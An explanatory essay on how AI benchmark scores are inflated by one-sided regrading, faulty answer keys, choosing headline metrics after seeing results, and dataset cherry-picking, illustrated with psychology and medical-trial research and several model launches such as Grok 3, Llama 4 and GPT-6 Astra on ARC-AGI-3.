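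*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*)

and the score after rechecking only the failures is *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*. The second figure is the more accurate one when *p* is above two thirds. Below that, the review makes matters worse. A model with 30 right answers would start with 32 and end with 33.5.

Rechecking only failures distorts comparisons between models more. If a company rechecks its own model's failures but uses a rival's first score, its model will score 71.5 and an equally good rival will score 68, a 3.5-point lead that comes entirely from the rechecking.

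The example assumes the grader is equally likely to err in either direction, but often it isn't. When the answer is a long number, a wrong answer will rarely match the key by accident. If the grader passed only 0.5% of wrong answers, rechecking the failures alone would give a score of 70.15, and few people would object. More wrong answers pass when questions are multiple-choice or the grader is lenient.

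*PhysMent* (2026), a physics test for language models, has a protocol for changing marks from fail to pass but not from pass to fail. It lists four acceptable reasons, registered in advance, such as trivial rounding or a different name for the right object. Registering the reasons prevents excuses invented for a particular answer, but it doesn't correct mistaken passes. The automatic grader accepts some answers if they contain the expected text, so a response that mentions the right object while choosing another might pass and never be reviewed.

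### When the answer key is wrong

Failures still need to be rechecked, because answer keys contain mistakes and good models increasingly expose them. In the example, grader errors caused only 3.5 of the 32 failures, or 11%. But for a model that is truly right 98% of the time, the same grader would wrongly fail 4.9 answers in 100 and rightly fail 1.9, so grader errors would cause 72% of the failures. Rechecking only the failures would overstate that model's score by just 0.1 points, while rechecking nothing would understate it by almost 5.

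Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which an expert could do in about a day or less. They then compared an AI agent's final answer to each problem, usually a number, with the specialist's. With web access, GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case after the specialists corrected their errors, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

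Chandra and colleagues do not say how many problems they mean by "several", but each is worth two percentage points. If there were four, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98% under the original answer keys. Without a recheck, the model would have lost points for the experts' mistakes.

As the paper describes it, the review was one-sided. Astra's apparent errors prompted the checks, and Chandra and colleagues mention no similar check of the answers that matched the key. The bias is probably small because the answers are hard to guess, so a wrong answer could match the key only if Astra and the specialist had made the same mistake. Both might have used the same faulty formula, for example. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which could lead to shared mistakes. One such mistake would lower Astra's score to 96%.

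Chandra and colleagues also didn't excuse Astra's only failure with web access, on a problem that asked for a differential equation to match a curve. The reference solution uses fractional derivatives and a time delay, and they concede that the problem might seem unfair. In a separate private chat, Astra guessed that the equation would need both features but couldn't find the right values. The researchers report this near miss and still count the problem as unsolved.

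A larger audit used both kinds of review. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics benchmarks. They attributed 308 apparent errors to three sources:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a right answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

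On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues saved the physicists' time by having them review only questions for which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a preliminary run. They then removed the faulty questions and tested the models again on the rest. This one-sided review can raise a score even if the model gets no additional answers right.

On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Those averages are equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202 and about 91 out of 116, so nearly all of the rise comes from the smaller denominator.

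Removing faulty questions is right in principle, since a model can't fairly fail a question that has no correct answer. But the auditors did not look for faulty questions among those Sol had passed. If there were ten, and Sol had matched a faulty answer key on all of them, removing those as well would lower its score from 78.7% to about 77%. Most of the increase would therefore remain even under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

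The other two benchmarks provide better evidence because the physicists checked every question in the audit set, including those the model had passed. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader and almost the same number of questions, so the model did gain marks, equivalent to about 12 more questions. One-sided checking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large increases on the other benchmarks.

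The auditors did not have the official answers to the last benchmark, CritPt, so they worked out their own for 56 of its 70 problems. Before they repaired any questions, Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with an official 32.3% on all 70. The choice of problems can't explain the gap, because even if every official mark had come from the 56, Sol would have scored only about 40% on them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading. But on both benchmarks, the physicists left some of the answers accepted by the final grader unreviewed, so the audits were two-sided for the questions but not for the individual marks.

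Reading the accepted answers can reveal other faults. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 154 physics solutions with correct final answers and found a reasoning error in 24 of them, though only two of the errors were substantive. They also found that the answer key was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of 99 questions. At least in this sample, faulty answer keys were a bigger problem than correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

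An auditor can also avoid the bias by choosing what to check without looking at the results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In the main audit, the agent saw the instructions and grading rules but no model's attempts. It looked for both tests that accept wrong answers and tests that reject right ones, and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Leaving out tasks with faults raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

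That is further evidence that benchmark faults count against models more often than they help them. It isn't decisive, because the audit defines a major fault as one that makes a task unsolvable. This definition covers tests that reject every good answer but not tests that accept bad ones, so removing major faults will tend to raise scores. The agent also makes mistakes. When people reviewed one set of 11 findings by hand, about 73% were fully correct.

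Reviewing every pass as well as every failure can take much more work. In the 100-question example, it would mean checking 100 answers instead of 32, about three times as many. A developer could instead check a random sample of the passes and estimate how many of the rest were marked wrongly. It could also mix the passes and failures and hide the original marks, so that reviewers have no reason to be more lenient with either group.

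### Would a close success lose its mark?

Even a fixed rule for partial credit can be lopsided if it gives marks to failures that were nearly successes and takes none from successes that were nearly failures. A practical test is to ask whether the developer would have marked down a success that was equally close to failing. Each excuse has a counterpart among the passes:

| Excuse for a failure | Success that deserves the same scrutiny |
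|---|---|
| The method was sound apart from one step | A right answer despite a faulty step |
| The question was ambiguous | An answer that happened to fit the key's reading of the question |
| The answer was 1.2% off, just outside a 1% tolerance | An answer that was 0.8% off, just inside it |
| The model solved the problem on another run | A success that the model failed to repeat |

A developer can sometimes reasonably leave a narrow success unquestioned. If a bridge part works at 0.8% off and breaks at 1.2%, the cutoff reflects a real difference, so the success should keep its mark and the failure should get none. If the cutoff is arbitrary and the 1.2% error does little harm, partial credit may be fair, but the 0.8% error should not get full marks while a slightly worse answer gets half.

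TheoPhysEval's results can be used to check the last excuse in the table. TheoPhysEval ran every agent once with web access and once without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems each time, but not the same 46. With web access, it failed one problem because it kept reaching its output limit, and another because it used starting values from a published paper instead of those in the question. Without web access, it solved both of these but failed two others that it had solved with web access.

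A developer could call the two failures with web access flukes and claim 48 out of 50, because Opus had shown that it could solve those problems. By the same reasoning, the two successes that Opus failed to repeat were also flukes, and discounting only those would give a score of 44. The score stays at 46 if the developer adjusts for both pairs or for neither.

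## Choosing the headline score after seeing the results

A developer can raise its headline score without changing any marks by choosing which score to show. The launch team in the invented engineering test did this when it picked the 90% over the 62% and the 75%. Psychologists and medical researchers have argued about this kind of choice for decades. Much of what they learned applies to AI tests, but not all of it, because a benchmark score is a different kind of thing from an experimental finding.

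### Predictions written after the fact

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the habit in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher does this by presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come first. Suppose a psychologist tests whether coffee improves memory and finds that it doesn't, but notices that the women in the study reacted faster after drinking it. She writes a paper whose introduction predicts faster reactions in women. Her figures are genuine, but readers will think the results could have contradicted her prediction, when in fact she based it on them.

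Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, which *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) examines one by one. Two matter most for test scores: chance results can become theories that are hard to get rid of, and researchers may not report what did not work (here, the failed prediction about memory). Kerr suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but conceded that the question was open.

The practice seems to be common, although estimates vary. Murphy (2019) estimates that at least 30% of researchers admit to it. Bell and Kampman (2021) give a figure of 54% in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, citing one of the surveys Murphy cites.

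### Four ordinary decisions

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that, if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. So a researcher who runs one fixed test for an effect that doesn't exist will get a false positive about 5% of the time.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who makes some ordinary decisions only after the data are in. They generated 15,000 random samples with no effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

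| Decision left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people to each group of 20 if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of these decisions would look normal in a published paper, but together they make a false finding more likely than not. The 9.5% figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcome measures. A lower correlation would raise the rate, because the measures would disagree more often and give researchers more choice between results.

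The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms while studying an effect that doesn't exist. It doesn't estimate how many published findings are false. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many articles have nonetheless quoted the paper that reported this figure to suggest that false positives are common.

Simmons and colleagues also used a real experiment to support the impossible claim that listening to a song can make people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040).

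Every sentence in the short version was true. The researchers then published the full account. They had tested 34 students, used a third song, and asked ten other questions that the short version left out. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no fixed stopping point. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

### One honest analysis is enough

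The simulated researcher tries several analyses and keeps one that works. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that someone who performs only one analysis, in good faith, can have the same problem if different data would have led them to a different analysis.

They write a test as *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* is the set of choices about what to exclude, combine and compare. If the researcher fixes *φ* beforehand, the p-value is valid. If the choices depend on the data, the test is *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), and the p-value is misleading even if the researcher calculated only one.

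One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told their critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but a result for red alone or pink alone would have fitted the hypothesis just as well. Beall and Tracy also counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as the fertile ones. Another team, publishing on a similar question in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Whichever option a researcher chooses, it can feel like the only one the theory allows.

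Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on p-values has to accept questions about what would have happened if the data had come out differently. A p-value measures how often chance would produce a result like the one observed, so it already depends on data other than those collected. Gelman and Loken admit that it may still seem unfair to criticize people for what they would have done with other data.

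An AI team can choose its headline score based on the results without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose a model's true score is 60% in both algebra and geometry, and the team tests it on 100 questions of each. Algebra scores higher, so the team features that score, reasoning that many of its customers work in finance. If geometry had scored higher, the team would have featured that score instead, citing its customers in architecture. The team tries no other metrics, reports the score accurately, and has a sensible reason for featuring it. But over many such tests, the featured score would average about 2.8 points too high, because the team would always pick the subject that happened to score higher.

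Gelman and Loken add that this would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurements were precise. If a model scores 95% on a test where its predecessor scored 20%, the choice between algebra and geometry cannot explain the gain. The risk is greatest when a developer claims a lead of two or three points on a test with a few hundred questions.

### Switched outcomes in medical trials

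Medical researchers have tried to limit such choices by declaring a trial's outcomes before it starts. The primary outcome, such as the death rate after a year, is the main basis for judging the treatment, so it resembles a headline metric. Secondary outcomes are other results of interest. Researchers have switched outcomes if their published report drops or demotes a declared outcome, or adds a new one, without saying so.

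In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the trial's earlier protocol or, if there was none, with its entry in a public register.

| | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction | 58 of 67 | 87% |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported | 74 of 97 | 76% |
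| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 | 55% |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365 | 5.4 per trial |

These counts measure how often reports departed from the plan, not how often the departure made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge motives or harm, but they cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In half of the trials, switching favored significant results.

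The reporting guidelines that Goldacre and colleagues applied allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change, and the project counted disclosed changes as correct. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and disclosed this. The editors of one journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair reason to change an outcome, but it doesn't explain why researchers should leave the change out of their report.

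The project sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published none, replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the register. Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took between one and seven hours per trial. The comparison was possible only because the trial researchers had recorded their outcomes in advance. If an AI developer hasn't published a list of its planned metrics, outsiders can't count how many it switched.

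### How one model gets hundreds of scores

Bell and Kampman apply Kerr's idea to machine learning. Researchers may test many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising, or choose the metric or the data set once they know the results. Researchers have many more such choices with today's language models.

Suppose a team has three reasonable prompts, two harnesses and two ways to score attempts (one try, or the most common of several answers). It can report the whole test or either of two subsets, and use any of three metrics. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible scores for one model. If the team can also choose which of three rivals to show beside its model, it has 324 possible comparisons. The team has to run the model again to try another prompt, but it may only need to edit a spreadsheet to try another subset, metric or rival.

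*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares test setups for language models, recording a separate result for each prompt, question format and number of worked examples. Here, too, almost all the computing time went to running the models, which took about 18,000 processor-hours on specialized chips. Calculating how reliable all the setups were took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

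Details that few readers would ask about can change a score a great deal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, answer 1,319 mathematics questions once, then scored the same saved text with three rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. In another experiment he changed only the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which was too short for it to finish, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

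These ranges exaggerate how much a developer could gain for its own model, since nobody would choose 0.08% or 54.59% as a headline score. The choice between Verma's two better rules changes the score by 2.5 points, and raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens adds 1.1. The poor settings could distort a comparison more, if a developer ran a rival's model with them without noticing or caring.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human bias and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

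Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room than behavioral experiments for choosing the headline score after seeing the results, because the benchmarks' questions and metrics are fixed. That is true if a developer uses a benchmark as published, with its official metric, but less true if the developer picks from dozens of benchmarks or builds its own harness.

The choice of prompt doesn't always matter much. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models that rated research for rigor, originality and significance. How well the ratings matched a reference standard usually depended more on the model than on the prompt. A developer with a much better model would probably lead with most of the prompts and gain little from searching for the best one.

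### The best of ten equal measures

How far can choosing the best score mislead if all the measures are equally good? Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and the developer measures it on ten separate sets of 200 questions, all equally difficult. The standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the truth by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0346, or about 3.5 points.

About two thirds of such scores fall between 56.5% and 63.5%. The highest of ten independent values from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the center. The best of the ten scores will therefore average

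60 + (1.54 × 3.46) ≈ 65.3%

which is about 5 points too high, even though nobody has changed an answer or a mark.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for choosing the headline score after seeing the results. For one score chosen in advance, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, and the whole range lies above the true score 2.5% of the time. If the developer prints the same margin around the best of ten scores, this happens about 22% of the time (1 − 0.975^10).

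Choosing the test after seeing the results can distort comparisons between models even more. Suppose an equally good rival model takes the same kinds of test, and the developer features the one on which its own model leads by the most. If chance affects the two models' scores independently, that lead will average about 7.5 points, because the developer benefits from the rival's bad luck as well as its own good luck. The lead will be smaller if both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

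Real measures usually overlap. Two scoring rules applied to the same 200 answers tend to rise and fall together, since a lucky batch of easy questions raises both. Suppose that every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*. Each score's error then has one part that all ten share and another part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so the developer can't gain from it by choosing. The separate part accounts for a fraction 1 − *r* of the variance, and the average excess shrinks to

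5.3 × √(1 − *r*) points.

Here is the average excess, in points, for different numbers of measures:

| Measures to choose from | Independent | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

With a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of 100 measures adds less than 3 points. Longer tests also reduce the effect of luck. With 2,000 questions per measure instead of 200, the best of ten independent scores would average only 1.7 points too high. Many of the 108 scores in the earlier example come from the same answers, so luck has less effect on the best score than their number suggests.

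### When the measures really differ

Scores can differ for reasons other than luck. The engineering model scored 62% under one rule and 90% under the other because the rules count different things. Each score would probably stay about the same on a new set of questions.

Suppose the ten measures have different true scores, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores might differ because some measures are stricter than others, or because some cover the model's strengths and others its weaknesses. With 200 questions per measure, the highest measured score will be, on average, about 16 points above the mean of the ten, three times the gap that luck alone produced.

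A longer test will not fix this. With 20,000 questions per measure, the margin of error shrinks to less than one point, but the best score is still about 15 points above the mean. The margin accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for the choice of measure. A reader who sees "75%, plus or minus 0.6" may take it for a very solid result, when it is solid only for that one measure.

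Repeating the test with new questions would expose a lucky score, because it would tend to fall back towards 60%. But a score from a lenient measure would stay high every time, and the developer could truthfully say that independent testers had confirmed it. Readers have to see the scores on the other measures to discover that the developer chose a lenient one.

Bell and Kampman recommend multiverse analysis, a remedy from psychology in which researchers report the results for every reasonable combination of choices. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to direct questions to different language models, uses a version that takes less work. Its analysis plan specifies three prompt templates in advance and requires a conclusion to hold across all of them, not just on the most favorable one.

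### Twenty data sets out of 85

A method can even look good when it is worse than the one it is meant to replace. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this using a public collection of data sets for classifying time series (measurements taken over time, such as recordings of a heartbeat). The paper includes a passage from an imaginary report on a new method called FQT. On 20 data sets from the archive, FQT beats a standard method every time, cutting the error rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points and in one case by 6.8.

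All those figures are real. FQT stands for "first quarter truncation", which means discarding the first quarter of every time series and using the standard method on the rest. The archive had 85 data sets at the time. Counting only improvements of at least one percentage point, FQT does better than the standard method on 19 of them and the same or worse on 66. (One of the 20 improvements was too small to count.) On a data set of medical images, its accuracy is 23 percentage points lower.

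Dau and colleagues concede that a real paper would have had to explain FQT, and that readers would have found it too crude to believe. But they argue that many more sophisticated methods could show the same pattern, with slightly better results on a few data sets and much worse results on most, without making readers suspicious.

Dau and colleagues quote published papers that used 22, 11 or 48 of the archive's data sets without justifying the selection, but are careful not to accuse anyone. The researchers may have chosen for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and an outsider can't tell whether they chose before or after seeing the results. Dau and colleagues praise one team for explaining that it used 17 data sets because they were small and its algorithm was slow. For several years, anyone who wanted the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it, and some broke the promise.

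When researchers test on only a few data sets, their choice of data sets can make many different methods look like the best. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets. Four is a typical number of data sets for a paper in this field, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could present 6 of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and 10 (77%) as among the top three. When Roque, Soares and colleagues increased the number of data sets from three to six, the risk of naming the wrong method as the best fell by about 40%.

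Reporting more benchmarks helps only if developers can't choose which ones to report. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, prove that someone who may choose and report up to nearly half of the available data sets can make a useless method look significantly better, and that this gets easier as the number of data sets grows. It gets easier because a significance test requires a smaller average advantage when more results are reported. Suppose the method's true advantage is zero and its measured advantage varies by chance from one data set to the next. If a researcher reports the best 5 of 10 results, their average will be just about large enough to pass the usual 5% test, so the method passes about half the time. The best 20 of 40 have a similar average, but the test requires only half as large an advantage, so the method almost always passes.

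Komiyama and Maehara also tried this with real data. Gradient boosting, a modern method, was more accurate than the much older logistic regression on most of 66 data sets. They could still make logistic regression appear significantly better by choosing which data sets to report. They also found that an inspector can detect that the published data sets were unusually favorable by testing both methods on further data sets that the reporter did not choose. The inspector doesn't need to know how many data sets the reporter tried.

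### "It is only a description"

A developer might accept all this but argue that it doesn't apply to benchmark scores, because Kerr and Simmons and colleagues were worried about hypotheses, which can be false, and a score only describes a result. On this view, if the model got 90% under a stated rule, that figure is true whatever the launch team's reasons for featuring it.

Gelman and Loken consider a similar reply from psychologists, who might say that different data would of course have led to a different paper, since a paper should report what the researchers found. They sympathize, but point out that a researcher who says this can no longer argue from the p-value and has only an observation, which readers must weigh against everything else they know.

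The objection is partly right. There can be no false positive without a hypothesis, so nobody should take the 60.7% from the psychology simulation and apply it to AI announcements. But few people want a benchmark score for its own sake. Komiyama and Maehara say that when someone reports a better algorithm, we expect it to do better on many other data sets too, and not only on the published ones. Verma suggests reading a result as a sentence that states the model, the method of measurement and the task along with the number. Selection does no harm to that sentence, but it can undermine what readers infer from it:

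| Statement | Effect of featuring the best of ten scores |
|---|---|
| "The model scored 65% on this test, with this prompt and scoring rule." | None. It remains true. |
| "The model will score about 65% on new questions of the same kind." | About 5 points too high on average, if the ten measures are equally good and independent. |
| "The model is good at engineering." | It depends on the other nine scores, which readers haven't seen. |

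The essay *The Costs of HARKing* uses the old comparison with a Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends that he is a good shot. The holes are where he says they are, so his friends would go wrong only if they bet on his next shot. A company that buys an AI model because of its headline score is likewise betting on how the model will perform in the future.

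Rubin offers a better defense of late choices, arguing that if a hypothesis follows from earlier theory and evidence, readers can judge it on those grounds, no matter when the researcher thought of it. In his example, a researcher has some students eat an apple every day, measures various outcomes and finds that their mood improved. She then finds earlier research suggesting that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. That research is a good reason for the hypothesis, even though she looked for it after seeing the result.

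By the same argument, if a customer can tolerate errors of up to 10%, the engineering model's 90% is the right figure for that customer, whether or not the company chose it in advance. This seems correct about the reason for the choice, but it leaves out the results that weren't chosen. If readers learned that the apples had made no difference to nineteen other outcomes, they would think the improvement in mood was more likely due to chance, even though the theory about vitamin C would be as plausible as before.

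Rubin relies partly on peer review and on public access to data and materials to reveal such things. But launch announcements don't go through peer review, and published scores seldom come with all the settings needed to rerun the test.

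## Headline choices in developers' own reports

Four launches since late 2024 led to public arguments about the score the developer had featured. Each score was real, but the same model, or a closely related one, also had a lower score.

| Launch | Higher figure | Lower figure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | Just over 25% on FrontierMath | About 10% | Computing power, problem set and version of the model |
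| xAI's Grok 3, February 2025 | 93.3% on AIME 2025 | About 77% | The most common of 64 answers, or a single answer |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 2nd on LMArena | 32nd | A special variant, or the model Meta released |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | The harness |

The public record rarely shows whether a developer featured the higher figure because it was higher. Outsiders usually can't see which tests the company planned, which scores it left out or when it got each result. For example, a company that decided a month before the test to use 64 attempts would publish the same chart as one that switched to 64 the night before the launch.

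### Sixty-four answers against one

Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, when xAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question. With one answer per question, it averaged about 77%. The competition has 30 questions across two papers, so these scores correspond to 28 and about 23 correct answers. xAI's announcement named the method, cons@64, so readers who knew the term could tell that the 93.3% was based on 64 answers per question.

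Critics objected mainly to xAI's comparison of Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The chart put Grok 3 ahead but left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score, and o3-mini-high was ahead when each model had one attempt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. But those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another, not with a competitor's.

xAI probably had both scores when it drew the chart, because the 64 answers behind the higher score also give the single-attempt average. Nothing public shows whether it would have featured the single-attempt score if Grok 3 had led on that one.

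### A variant that Meta did not release

On the website LMArena, people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, enough for second place. It attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" and noted in small print under a chart that it had optimized this version for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

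Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters. The news site BusinessGhana reported that Meta had admitted promoting scores for a different version from the one developers could get. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, later said the company had fudged the results.

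Of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence that the choice followed the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes one rating has seen results before choosing, although outsiders can't confirm that it picked the highest. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd, so the special variant probably pleased voters more than the released model. The rating was misleading because it belonged to a model that customers could not use.

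### o3 in December and o3 in April

When OpenAI demonstrated o3, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. It said at the time that the score came from aggressive use of computing power. Epoch AI, which had built the test, ran it on the released model in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%.

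To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that the two scores came from different versions of the test, with 180 and 290 problems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had also tested o3 in December, said the released model was a different one, tuned for use in products. OpenAI similarly said it had optimized the released o3 for speed and practical use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's 10%, but few people noticed it.

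According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had funded FrontierMath's development and apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day of the o3 demonstration. The funding gave readers a reason to want an independent check. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI did not choose the benchmark because of o3's score, since the company had invested in it before o3 had a score on it. OpenAI could still have decided after the test how much computing power to feature, or whether to mention FrontierMath at all.

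### One set of puzzle games, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which created the test, originally ran every model in the Standard harness, minimal software that is the same for all developers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff examined some of the games and found two problems in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed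 175,000 characters. The staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a long conversation. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Outsiders can rarely see the order of events in such cases, but here OpenAI described it. The company saw a low score, looked for a cause and changed the harness. It says low scores on another public benchmark had earlier led it to the same kind of fault. This review is one-sided unless OpenAI looks as hard at harnesses that produce surprisingly high scores. But the change would have been justified whatever the score was, because OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, and any programmer can turn them on. That makes 38.3% the better guide to what customers get. OpenAI also published both figures and said which games they covered.

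When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the two settings had been public for five weeks, so OpenAI had not devised them to suit Astra's results. It could still choose which result to feature. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in the Standard harness and in a Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
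|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph without naming the harness. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the score at maximum effort, and 99.9%, at high effort, is the highest of the six scores. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched from the maximum-effort score to the highest score shortly before publication, although the better result may simply have arrived late. The switch added 1.3 points, far less than the 37 points added by the choice of harness.

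Readers made their biggest mistake when comparing Astra with its predecessor, Sol. Many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Faisal (2026) says in the opening lines of *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% required a special setup. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work and lower cost instead of a test score. From one model launch to the next, the score rose by 0.1 points with the Provider Adapter and by 7.6 with the Standard harness, so only the lower figure still had room to show progress.

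The right figure depends on whether memory counts as part of the model or part of the software around it. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, where the model must decide which notes to keep. OpenAI advises people who compare models to rely on tests that use its settings, because those match real use. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. A customer choosing between two companies' models needs either the same harness for both or the best harness for each. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also gained from a different harness, going from 30.2% to clearing every level with one built by Nvidia.

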